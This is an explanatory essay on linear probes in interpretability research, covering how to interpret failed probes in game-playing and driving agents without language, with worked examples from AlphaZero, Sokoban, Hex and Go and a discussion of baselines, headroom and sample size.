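# What a failed probe shows about the concepts of an AI agent without language

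## What is a probe, and when has it failed?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks. A network passes an input, such as a chess position or a robot's sensor readings, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a move. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations. No engineer has assigned a meaning to any of these numbers, and a printout of them looks like noise.

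A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a human concept, such as "threat" or "goal", from a network's activations, without changing the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) used the word for simple classifiers that they attached to the layers of image-recognition networks. They compared these probes to thermometers, which take readings in many places without affecting what they measure. Much of the later work studied networks that process language, but researchers have also probed chess programs, puzzle solvers and driving policies.

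A probe's result is fairly easy to interpret when it predicts the concept well. If the probe predicts badly but the agent still plays or drives well, the failure could have several quite different explanations, and there are few other ways to find out which is right when the agent has no language.

### Concepts as functions

Before training a probe, a researcher has to express the concept in a form that a computer can evaluate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021), a study of DeepMind's self-taught chess program, defines a concept as a user-chosen function c that assigns a number to every input x. Its simplest example is the bishop pair, for which c(x) is 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts, such as the difference in the number of pawns, take many values. The value c(x) is the concept label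 of the situation x. It depends on the position and on the user's choice of function, not on the network.

The probe is a second function, g, which receives the activations in place of the situation. Training adjusts g until g(activations) comes as close as possible to c(x) over a large set of examples. In a linear probe, g multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

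g(a) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Researchers keep g this simple on purpose. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* that if g is extremely complex, it is unclear what a good fit shows about the network. A powerful enough probe could itself compute the concept from whatever information about the input the activations retain.

### One probe, step by step

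An invented agent lives on an eight-by-eight grid with walls, coins and enemies. It earns points for coins and loses when an enemy catches it. Enemies move one square per turn, up, down, left or right. The concept is "an enemy can reach me next move".

To collect situations, the researcher first lets the agent play a few thousand games and saves the board at every turn. A competent agent keeps its distance, so the concept may hold on only 5 boards in 100, and she will want more of those. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) had the same difficulty in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, with agents that play chess on boards of 4×5 and 6×6 squares. They let many versions of their agents play one another, added noise to the choice of moves, and sampled until they had 250,000 positions in which a concept held and 250,000 in which it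 did not.

Next, a few lines of code label each board. The label is 1 if an enemy stands on a square next to the agent and no wall separates them, and 0 otherwise.

She then feeds every board to the trained network again and records the activations of one layer, say 32 numbers per board. This gives her a table with one row per board, and each row holds the 32 numbers and a label.

She fits a logistic regression, the usual linear probe for a yes-or-no concept, to this table. It computes the weighted sum s = w₁a₁ + … + w₃₂a₃₂ + b and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2 and p is 0.88, so the probe outputs yes. Fitting means gradually changing the weights until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. McGrath and colleagues, like Hammersborg and Strümke,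 add a penalty on the size of the weights, which drives many of them to zero and makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training data.

Finally, she scores the probe on boards it was not trained on. These should come from other games, preferably on other maps. Successive boards in a game are nearly identical, so if one were in the training set and the next in the test set, the probe could score well by memorisation alone.

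*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment similar to this invented one. The researchers studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. They labeled each square up, down, left or right for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never" if it wouldn't. The agent has 32 activations per square in each layer, so with five labels the smallest probe needed only 160 weights. They trained it on 3,000 games and tested it on 1,000 games from a separate set of levels. No rule could compute these labels from the board, because they depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to let each game finish before labeling its earlier positions.

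### Reading the score

A probe for a yes-or-no concept can be scored by its accuracy, the share of situations it classifies correctly. Researchers first balance the data, with as many positive cases as negative ones, so that guessing yields 50 percent. Accuracy on the raw grid-world data would be misleading, because if the concept holds on 5 boards in 100, a probe that always answers no is right 95 percent of the time. McGrath and colleagues also rescale the result to 2 × accuracy − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

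Balancing is awkward when some of a concept's labels are much rarer than others. In Sokoban, for example, most squares are labeled "never". Bush and colleagues instead used the macro F1 score, which is the average of a separate score for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Both false alarms and misses lower a label's score.

For concepts that take a range of values the standard measure is r-squared:

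r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared distances of the labels from their mean)

Say the concept is the number of moves the nearest enemy needs to reach the agent. On four boards the labels are 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3, and the probe predicts 2, 2, 3 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2. The squared distances from the mean add up to 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14, so r² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. r² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always predicts the mean of 3.

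Whether 0.86 is a good score depends on what it is compared with. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, makes this point with an imaginary score of 87.8 and lists possible comparisons. Zero is seldom the right one. In the grid-world, boards with many enemies also tend to have one close by, so simply counting enemies might give the correct answer on 70 percent of a balanced set. A probe that is right 72 percent of the time would then have found almost nothing in the activations beyond what the count provides, even though its rescaled score of 0.44 is well above 0.

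The most common remedy is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input and see how much the activations add. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) report only this difference when they compare driving policies in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, because one policy receives a single moment as input and another receives five. A second comparison is with an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained digit recogniser already cut a probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent. Hammersborg and Strümke could detect two of their four chess concepts, a lead in material and an available checkmate, in the 6×6 agent at the start of its training. They also ran their probes on randomly assigned labels, to check whether the probes would succeed with any labels, and got scores of about 0 in every layer.

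In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score has no fixed meaning until we know how well simple inputs already predict the same thing. He calls that level the floor, and he calls the best score the full input allows the ceiling. A probe has therefore failed if its score on new data is no better than simple features of the input already allow, even if that score is well above zero.

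### Reading out and using

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can predict the label from the activations in situations outside the training data. If the score also beats the baseline, the network has made the information easier to extract from the activations than from the input.

A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the decoded information to choose its actions. That information may be a by-product of another computation, or the probe may rely on something that tends to accompany the concept rather than on the concept itself.

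In an intervention, researchers change the agent's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as they would expect if it used the concept. In the grid-world, they could add the activation pattern for "an enemy can reach me" when the board is safe and see whether the agent retreats.

Belinkov recounts how Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, from a language model's activations and found that a high probe score did not necessarily mean a large loss of performance after the removal. The results were more favourable in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one, and added the probe's weight vectors to the activations to steer it onto the long one. When the route was the agent's own path, this worked in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, against roughly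 30 percent for random vectors of similar size. When the route was a box's path, the rates were 56 to 81 percent against 4 to 32 percent. The results for random vectors varied widely between runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, though the advantage itself is hard to dispute in the last layer.

The driving study offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Jeon and colleagues altered what the policy's activations encoded about another vehicle, and the car's own plan changed in 36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64 cases for their three models. But they read that plan with a second probe and did not measure where the car went.

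Interventions can also fail. McGrath and colleagues warn that an edit may push a network into states it never enters in normal operation, after which its later layers compute nonsense. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict how an environment will develop. Because of this risk, it compares each edit with no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target.

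### Agents that use no language

A non-language agent is a trained system that chooses actions but neither reads nor writes natural language. The chess and Sokoban agents qualify, and so do the driving policies of Jeon and colleagues, which receive the positions of vehicles and a map. Many current robot policies don't qualify because they take written instructions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) and *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) both apply linear probes to policies that take such instructions, using much the same method as above. Researchers can change a policy's instruction from "pick up the ketchup" to "pick up the milk" and see what changes in the activations, but a chess network has no written instruction to change.

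Researchers can't ask a chess network whether it represented the king as being in danger, and it produces no written reasoning to compare with a probe's result. The probe's only link to the human concept is its labels, which have to come from outside the network.

Rules are the cleanest source of labels. Hammersborg and Strümke say that a concept should ideally be defined in code, and that researchers also need a fast simulator to produce enough examples. Where no rule works, the label can come from what happened next, as in Sokoban. Jeon and colleagues did this with recorded traffic, dividing the car's surroundings into 64 cells and labelling each vehicle with the cell it occupied one to four seconds later. The third option is to have a person or a machine label the examples. *LICORICE* (2024), a method for training agents on concept labels, used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the annotator. The resulting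 agents reached 83 and 88 percent of the maximum reward in two simple environments, but GPT-4o struggled to label three others accurately, including the video games Pong and Boxing. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models could label.

### Four explanations of a failure

The smaller of Hammersborg and Strümke's two chess agents learned to play its 4×5 game optimally, but their probe for "in check", one of the most basic threats in chess, found only a weak trace of the concept throughout training. The same probe did clearly better in the 6×6 agent. Jeon and colleagues found a similar weakness when they probed for the other vehicle before a simulated collision. The signal stayed weak and diffuse at four, three and two seconds before impact, and became concentrated near the car only in the last second.

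They conclude that the policies fail to predict the dangerous vehicle in time. They also grant that their cells, 12.5 metres on a side, are coarse and may blur finer behaviour. According to Belinkov, researchers commonly take a low score to mean that the property is missing from the network or present in no usable form. That covers only part of what can produce one. There are four explanations, and more than one can hold at once:

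- The test was too weak, for instance because of too few examples, faulty labels or the wrong layer, and missed a concept that is there.
- The encoding is nonlinear, so that the activations hold the concept but no weighted sum of them recovers it.
- There is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the distinctions the agent draws between situations do not line up with the human concept.
- The representation is absent, and nothing in the activations carries the concept in a form that the agent could use.

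## What happened when AlphaZero was probed for threats?

AlphaZero is a self-taught chess program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its neural network takes in a position and returns an estimate of who will win and a probability for every move. Monte Carlo tree search then uses both to look ahead. McGrath and colleagues probed the network without the search.

Their study came out in 2021, and researchers have since paid more attention to baselines and to interventions like those in Sokoban. The study is still worth examining in detail because it reports a weak probe score for "threats" in a program that plays far better than any human, and it contains several clues to what went wrong.

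### Concepts borrowed from another engine

The researchers took many of their concept functions from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose programmers wrote its evaluation function by hand. That function scores features such as material, king safety and threats separately, then adds up the scores. The researchers also wrote 116 concepts themselves, including "mate threat" and "can capture the opponent's queen".

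The positions came from a database of expert-level games. For concepts with continuous values, such as the Stockfish scores, the training set held 100,000 of them. AlphaZero's network keeps 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so a layer has 16,384 activations and a linear probe needs as many weights. That leaves only about six positions per weight, which is why the penalty on the size of the weights matters here. The probe minimises a sum of two terms:

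Σ (w·a + b − c(x))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first term is the squared error over all positions. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds λ per unit of weight.

McGrath and colleagues trained separate probes for different layers and stages of AlphaZero's training, which shows where in the network and when in training a concept becomes readable. As controls, they probed the raw input, which gives Garg's floor, and trained probes on random targets. The ceiling needs no experiment here because a Stockfish score is a fixed function of the position. The full input therefore determines the Stockfish score, and a low probe score cannot result from information missing from the input.

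### Threats in general and threats in particular

The probes recovered Stockfish's total score with an r² above 0.75. They did relatively poorly on its "threats" score, where their accuracy peaked in an early layer and then dropped. For some pawn concepts, accuracy stayed near zero. But the probes did well on "mate threat" and "can capture the opponent's queen", which are about as clear as threats get in chess.

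The probe's failure is less odd than it sounds, because Stockfish's threats score adds up bonuses for several situations, such as a pawn attacking a more valuable piece, or an attacked piece that has no defender. The programmers tuned the size of each bonus to make Stockfish play well. To predict the score, a probe has to recover every situation that contributes much to it and weight them correctly relative to one another.

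A low r² for a composite score can hide parts that a probe recovers well, as an invented example shows. Suppose a threats score is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: attacks on the queen, with a variance of 1, attacks on the rooks, also 1, and attacks on everything else, 8. A probe recovers the queen and rook parts with an r² of 0.9 each and the remainder with an r² of 0.1. If its errors on the three parts are also uncorrelated, the unexplained variance is 0.1 + 0.1 + 7.2 = 7.4 out of 10. The composite r² is therefore only 0.26, even though the network encodes nearly all the information about attacks on the two most valuable kinds of piece.

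The comparison in AlphaZero isn't quite this clean. The researchers wrote "mate threat" and "can capture the opponent's queen" as separate functions, which are not terms of Stockfish's sum. Both are also yes-or-no concepts, and high accuracy on a yes-or-no question can't be compared directly with a high r² on a continuous score. The two successes do show that AlphaZero's network represents some threats in a form that a linear probe can read, which someone who had seen only the composite score might have doubted. A stricter test would compute each of Stockfish's bonuses separately and train a probe for each.

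### Three explanations for the weak score

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may value threats differently from Stockfish. The rise and fall across the layers fits this well. A network that learns to predict the winner would benefit from computing early on which pieces are under attack. But nothing in that training favors the weights Stockfish gives those attacks, and the later layers may combine them with other information using different weights. The two specific concepts also fit, since neither depends on Stockfish's weights. If this is right, the low score is a mild case of ontology mismatch. This would not be very surprising, because researchers have since extracted ideas from AlphaZero that were new to grandmasters.

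They also suspect the sparsity penalty, because it makes a concept harder to recover when the network distributes it over many activations. Suppose a concept has the value 1 and a single activation of 1 encodes it. A weight of 1 recovers it, with a penalty of λ. If the same signal is spread over 100 activations of 0.1 each, the sum of their squares is still 1, but the probe needs a weight of 0.1 on every one of them (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), and the penalty rises to 10λ. The probe may then reach a lower total loss by missing part of the concept.

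The penalty doesn't make probes fail in general, since other probes did well under it. The probe for capturing the queen succeeded even though a queen can stand on any square, so the evidence for its capture might also be scattered over the network's 64 squares. This makes the penalty a less likely explanation for the failure on threats but doesn't rule it out, because the network could gather the information about the queen in one place and leave the information about lesser threats scattered. Lowering λ, or using a penalty that doesn't favour zeros, would be an easy way to test this.

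The remaining possibility they raise is that the network encodes the information nonlinearly. The drop after the early peak is compatible with this, since later layers could keep the information but store it in another form. The results for the pawn concepts are compatible with it too. The input contains the location of every pawn, and it is hard to believe that the first layers have already lost it. But whether two pawns stand on the same file, for example, depends on a combination of squares, which a weighted sum of squares can't express. A near-zero score for such a concept is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

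None of these observations rules out either of the other explanations, and all three could be true at once. But they are evidence against the simplest reading, that AlphaZero has no representation of threats.

### The twelve outliers

More direct evidence came from the probe's mistakes. An r² summarises thousands of errors in one number, so it doesn't show which positions they come from. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the prediction from AlphaZero's activations was furthest from Stockfish's score. In twelve of these outliers, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. In all twelve, White could take Black's queen.

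A natural explanation is that a hand-written evaluation function scores the board as it stands and leaves captures to the engine's search. It still counts a queen that is about to be captured, perhaps with a small deduction because she is under attack. AlphaZero's network learned to predict how games end, and for that purpose the queen is worth almost nothing. Its activations therefore indicate a much better position for White than the label does. This lowers the probe's r², although most chess players would agree with AlphaZero's evaluation.

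Chance is not a plausible explanation, even with only twelve positions. If White could take the queen in half of all positions, which is surely far too high an estimate, twelve out of twelve would happen by luck once in 4,096 tries. A more serious limitation is that the outliers are extreme by definition, so they don't show whether the many smaller errors have the same cause. They also concern the evaluation of the whole position, so they support the idea that AlphaZero values threats differently without proving that this lowered the separate threats score. Somebody could test that by removing every position with a capturable queen and checking how much the scores improve.

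### A method for failed probes

The AlphaZero study suggests two checks to make before drawing any conclusion from a failed probe. Researchers can split a composite concept into parts and probe for each, and they can sort the errors by size and look for something the worst ones have in common.

Suppose a researcher studying the grid-world from the previous section labels each board with a "danger" score that adds up points for nearby enemies, dead ends and blocked exits. If the probe for this score fails, she can train separate probes for each part, such as "an enemy can reach me next move" and "I am in a dead end". She might find that only the dead-end probe fails. That leaves a much smaller puzzle, and she can next check whether the agent walks into dead ends.

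Next she lists the boards on which the "enemy can reach me" probe was most confidently wrong. If they have nothing in common, the likely cause is noise or too little data. If nearly all of them show an adjacent enemy boxed in by two other enemies, her labelling rule may have a bug, or the agent may treat such an enemy as harmless. She can't tell which from the pattern alone, but she can use it to choose which boards to build for the next experiment.

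Someone who looks at twelve boards for long enough will find something they share, so a pattern needs testing on new positions. Splitting has a similar problem, since one part out of thirty may score well by luck.

Data can also be split by something other than concept. Jeon and colleagues split their driving data by the time left before a collision. A single average over all four seconds would have hidden how late the signal for the other vehicle became clear.

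Hammersborg and Strümke probed their small chess agents for each threat separately. The 4×5 agent represented "in check" only weakly, but it developed clear representations of a threat to the opponent's queen and, later in training, of an available checkmate. A composite of the three would have received a middling score, without showing which one was weak. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected check to matter a great deal, because a player in check has very few legal moves. They think the most likely reason for the weak result is that legal moves make up a smaller share of all moves on the tiny board than on larger ones. They did not test this, and it is not obvious why that share would affect the need to represent check.

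### Hex: concepts of little use to the agent

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style agent on a 9×9 board. The agent won 92 percent of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong conventional program. The same team had presented probes for Hex in a workshop paper earlier that year, with Forde as first author.

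The researchers chose nine patterns that human players learn. Seven help the player who owns them. One of these is the bridge, a pair of cells that guarantees a connection because the opponent can block only one. The other two patterns are about moves to avoid. A dead cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. For each pattern, the researchers generated about 2,500 boards. In the boards without the pattern, they used the same kinds of pieces but scattered those that would have formed it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which keeps the information but destroys its meaning in Hex. The probe's score was its accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones.

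Dead and captured cells scored lower than the other concepts. This result is more informative than most because Lovering and colleagues also tested how the agent plays. They let it continue from boards that contained such cells, and in 25 percent of these tests the fully trained agent wasted a move on one.

The reason is probably the training, which rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one position where the agent had nearly won, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations, and its network rated most available moves above 0.98 out of 1. In such a position, a move into a dead cell does not threaten the win. The agent therefore gains little from recognizing dead cells, and both the probe and the agent's play suggest that it recognizes them imperfectly. The researchers did not check whether a mistake in the representation leads to a mistake in play on the same board,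 so the link between the two remains a correlation.

The patterns called ladders also gave low scores, but for a different reason. In a ladder, one player pushes along the edge of the board and the other has to block every move. The probes detected ladders easily, but they did so almost as easily on the rearranged boards used as a control. Lovering and colleagues think this is because ladders occur only along the edges and so come in few configurations. The resulting small margin reveals little about the agent. In the tests of play, where the agent had to use a pattern or lose, it learned to use all seven helpful patterns, including ladders. Those tests are also imperfect, because the agent could pass any of them by noticing that the opponent was about to complete a chain and blocking it.

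Dead cells and ladders both got low scores, so a reader needs the control's own score and the agent's play to tell the two cases apart.

### Go: the same concept under two labels

*Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compared two sources of labels for Go. The study used about 9,500 games on full-size boards, with some 458,000 comments by human reviewers, and probed two networks. One had learned by imitating recorded games. The other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement, much like AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero.

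The researchers wrote rules to detect four patterns on the board: walls, eyes, cuts and ladders. For each of 30 Go terms, they also labelled positions by whether the accompanying comment contained the term. They measured each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

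The four rule-based patterns reached average AUCs of 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks. The terms from the comments averaged 0.68 and 0.70. "Atari", the Go word for a threat to capture stones on the next move, scored 0.69 and 0.73. Three of the concepts appear in both lists and allow a direct comparison:

| Word in the comment | Imitation network | Reinforcement network |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.70 | 0.74 |
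| Eye | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | 0.64 | 0.65 |

A researcher who had only the comments might have concluded that strong Go networks barely represent a wall, a row of at least four stones of one colour. Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the gap to noise in the comments. Reviewers mention things that never happened in the game and leave out what both players can see for themselves. Some of the terms are also everyday words, such as "up", which had the lowest scores, 0.56 and 0.58 for the two networks. The two networks' scores for the terms had a correlation of 0.97, although the networks differ in design, training and input. This would be expected if the scores depend mainly on how people use the words and only slightly on what either network represents. The high scores for the rule-based patterns are also only weak evidence of what the networks have learned, because simple rules can compute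 these patterns from the raw board.

Ladders had by far the lowest scores of the four rule-based patterns, though they were easier to decode from ELF OpenGo than from the imitation network. A ladder in Go is a capturing race that can run across the entire board, so a network has to take distant stones into account. Noisy comments can't explain the low scores, since the labels came from a rule. Ladders are a known weakness of Go programs, and the imitation network often misplayed them. This evidence from play is anecdotal, but it agrees with the probe results, as it did for dead cells in Hex.

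### Stockfish's own network

Stockfish, the engine that supplied the labels for probing AlphaZero, has since replaced its hand-written evaluation function with a neural network. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed that network and found clear differences between its evaluations and those of the hand-written function. The hand-written scores are therefore not a neutral standard for what a strong chess program ought to represent, and even the newer Stockfish might fail a test that uses them as labels.

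In *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, a thesis on explaining game-playing agents, Pálsson (2024) reports that a concept's probe score is only moderately correlated with its importance. A concept with a mediocre score may therefore matter more to the agent's play than one with an excellent score.

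## Could this test have found the concept?

A failed probe counts against a concept only to the extent that the same test would have succeeded if the concept were there. Suppose a test detects a concept with probability s when it is present, and wrongly reports it with probability f when it is absent. A failure then multiplies the odds that the concept is present by (1 − s)/(1 − f). If s is 95 percent and f is 5 percent, that factor is about 0.05, so even odds fall to about a 5 percent chance that the concept is present. If s is only 30 percent and f is unchanged, the factor is 0.74 and the chance falls only to 42 percent. Researchers rarely know s exactly, but they can look for faults in the test that lower it.

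### Faults in the labels, the data and the probe

Suppose the grid-world researcher's code mislabels 20 percent of her boards at random. Even a probe that recovers the concept perfectly will then agree with only 80 percent of the labels. In general, a probe with true accuracy a scores a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e against labels with error rate e, so a probe that is right on 75 percent of boards scores 65 percent. Random errors like these can't hide a strong signal, but they can make a weak one hard to distinguish from the baseline. She can estimate e by checking a few hundred labels by hand.

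Systematic labeling errors do more harm than random ones, because more data doesn't average them out. If the researcher's code doesn't account for walls, it labels an enemy on the far side of a wall as dangerous, and the probe is then trained to detect a concept the agent has no use for.

Another common fault is having too few positive cases. If the concept holds on 5 boards in 100, then 2,000 boards contain only 100 positive cases. A probe on a layer with thousands of activations can separate those 100 boards from the rest in many accidental ways, so it scores well on its training data and badly on new boards. To check for this, the researcher can retrain the probe on a quarter and on half of the data, which takes little compute. If the score on new boards is still rising when the probe trains on all the data, she needs more boards.

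If the probe also scores low on its training data, the penalty on its weights may be too strong for it to fit those examples, as McGrath and colleagues suspected for threats in AlphaZero. But the activations may also contain no pattern for the probe to fit, so the researcher should try weaker penalties before deciding which explanation is right.

The probe may also be attached in the wrong place. Probes for threats in AlphaZero scored highest in an early layer, so probing only the last layers would have given a weaker result. The time step matters too, because an agent with memory could detect an enemy on one turn and keep only the plan to turn left on the next. A logging error could also pair each board's activations with the next board's label. The remedy is to probe every layer and several time steps, but with twenty layers to test, one is more likely to score well by chance. The researcher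 should therefore pick the layer on one set of games and score it on another.

Finally, the agent's input may lack the information needed to detect the concept. If the agent can't see through doors, its network can't learn to tell whether an enemy is standing behind one. A probe for "an enemy is behind this door" will fail, but we can't infer anything from that failure about how the agent represents enemies.

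### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg offers a way to separate what a network fails to represent from what its input fails to provide. He calls the gap between the floor and the ceiling the headroom, and expresses a probe's score as the share of the headroom that it recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the grid-world, counting enemies set a floor of 70 percent, and the probe scored 72 percent. The ceiling is 100 percent because the agent sees the whole board and a rule computes the label from it, so U is 0.02/0.30, or about 0.07. With thick fog, if the best possible predictor reached only 74 percent, the same probe score would give a U of 0.02/0.04, or 0.5, meaning the agent had extracted half of what was available beyond the enemy count.

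For concepts with a range of values, Garg defines both reference points through variance. With T for the target and O for the simple inputs, the floor is

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E averages it over the data. The ceiling uses the same formula, with the full input in place of O. Because a network computes its activations from its input, no probe can exceed the ceiling except by chance on a small test set. For an agent with memory, the full input must include everything the agent has observed so far.

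Garg proves that headroom can vanish in two ways when the network has to infer a hidden variable Z. Suppose some enemies in the grid-world can move two squares per turn but look the same as the slow ones. Z is an enemy's speed, O is its distance, and the additional evidence X is how it has moved so far. The target is still whether the enemy can reach the agent on the next move.

In the first case, which he calls weak target sensitivity, the target barely depends on Z. An enemy one square away can reach the agent at either speed, and an enemy five squares away can't reach it at all. Only at a distance of two does speed matter. If the data contain few such boards, distance alone predicts nearly every label and the floor rises to the ceiling. The bound for this case is

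headroom ≤ E[L(O)² × Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

where L(O) is the most that T can change per unit of change in Z.

The second case is weak identification, in which the evidence says little about Z. If the enemies have stood still until now, their past moves don't reveal their speed, and the ceiling falls to the floor. The bound is

headroom ≤ M² × MI(X; Z | O) / (2 × Var(T))

where M is the largest difference that Z can make to T, and MI, the mutual information, measures how much X reveals about Z beyond what O does.

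### When the data lose the information

Garg tested the method on small networks that learned to do meta-analysis, the pooling of several studies of the same effect. Each example consisted of 32 simulated studies. The network received each study's effect estimate and its sampling variance σ², and had to predict the overall effect. The true effect also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that the network was not given. The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σ² + τ²), so a network that combines the studies well has to infer τ² from how widely the estimates scatter.

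The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor was what the sampling variances alone predict, and the ceiling was what the variances and the estimates predict together. Since the data came from a known formula, he could compute both by numerical integration. He then moved the networks to data in which sampling noise, rather than real differences between studies, caused most of the variation. The largest network gave these results:

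| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (r²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe score fell because information was lost from the data rather than from the network's representation. The ceiling fell even further than the score, and the network recovered about the same share of what remained. (The small rise in U is well within the variation between training runs.) Most of the loss came from weak identification, since the ceiling dropped by 0.35 while the floor rose by only 0.08. The network's prediction error also grew twelvefold, and anyone who saw only that and the falling score would have concluded that the representation had broken down.

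Subtracting the floor without dividing by the headroom would have given the wrong answer here. With linear probes throughout, the gain from adding the activations to the simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31, which makes the representation look half as good. Jeon and colleagues report this kind of difference for their driving policies. The weak signal they found four seconds before a collision may therefore partly reflect a low ceiling, because it may be impossible to tell that far ahead which cell the other vehicle will occupy. Training the strongest available predictor on the full input would show how much of the weakness comes from the policy.

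The experiment used tiny networks, with 3,300 to 794,000 parameters, and its ceilings were exact only because the data were simulated. Otherwise, researchers have to estimate the ceiling by training the best predictor they can. If that predictor is poor, the estimated ceiling is too low and U is too high. When Garg couldn't estimate a ceiling, he set it to 1, which makes U too low. An estimated floor can also be too low, because a better predictor might get more out of the simple inputs.

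U also becomes erratic when the floor leaves little room for improvement. In published probes for the personal attributes of a chatbot's users, the wording of the conversation alone predicted the labels with 92 to 98 percent accuracy. For education, a probe about four points below the floor had a U of −1.17. In such cases Garg compares the raw score with the floor directly. This comparison is enough to reveal some failures. A published probe for the locations of places in New York City reached an r² of 0.22 in the smaller of two language models, but the spelling of the names alone gave 0.33. A linear probe for the board in the game Othello also fell below its floor.

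Game-playing agents are among the easiest cases for this method because the ceiling is often known to be 1, as it was for AlphaZero and the Stockfish scores. Choosing the simple inputs still takes judgement, and Garg recommends choosing them before looking at any probe scores, or reporting several floors from increasingly rich inputs.

### How many test cases are enough?

A probe that gets 52 percent of a balanced test set right seems to have found nothing. How much that means depends on the size of the set. The usual 95 percent interval for an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is

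p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a probe scores 52 percent on 100 cases, the margin is 9.8 points, so its real accuracy could be anywhere from about 42 to 62 percent. That range includes 60 percent, which might be an interesting result. With 10,000 cases, the margin shrinks to about one point and the interval runs from 51 to 53 percent. This excludes 60 percent, but it also excludes 50, so the probe does slightly better than chance. Whether that is evidence about the network depends on the floor, which might also be 52 percent.

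It is better to do this calculation before the experiment. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a real accuracy of 60 percent from guessing, a researcher needs about 200 test cases. A real accuracy of 52 percent requires about 4,900, because detecting a margin over guessing one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many cases.

These figures assume independent cases, but boards from the same game aren't independent. If m boards come from each game and their errors have a correlation of r, then n boards give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 10,000 boards from 50 games and a modest correlation of 0.1, that is 10,000/20.9, or about 480 independent boards, and the margin grows from one point to four and a half. Adding games reduces the margin far more than adding boards from the same games.

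A narrow interval also describes only the probe that was tested. If that probe had too little training data or was attached to the wrong layer, 10,000 test cases will measure its performance precisely but won't show whether a better probe would have found the concept.

### Positive controls and untrained networks

A positive control is a concept that researchers know is in the network and probe in the same way as the target. If the probe can't find the control either, the test was at fault. The agent's own next move is an obvious candidate, since the network has to compute it, but it is rather easy to find, particularly in the last layers. A control is more convincing when it resembles the target in how often it occurs, how many values it can take and how precisely the probe has to locate it on the board.

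Hammersborg and Strümke's weak result for "in check" meets this standard fairly well, although they did not present it this way. Their probes clearly detected a threat to the opponent's queen in the same 4×5 agent, with labels that also came from code. A general fault in the data or the probes is therefore unlikely, though the label for check could still contain an error.

An untrained network with random weights usually serves as a baseline for successes, but the comparison is also useful after a failure. If the probe succeeds on the untrained network and fails on the trained one, with the same boards and labels, then neither the labels nor the number of boards can be the main problem. Training has removed the information from that layer or changed its form. If the probe fails on both networks, the comparison is inconclusive, because the test may be too weak or the concept may take more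 computation than a random network performs.

### Face areas in the macaque brain

Neuroscientists can sometimes check what a decoder misses by measuring the same brain region with a much finer instrument. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao did this for the patches of the macaque brain that respond to faces in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (2015). They trained decoders on fMRI scans, which track blood oxygen, and on recordings from individual neurons. According to the science magazine Discover, the monkeys saw images of five men's faces.

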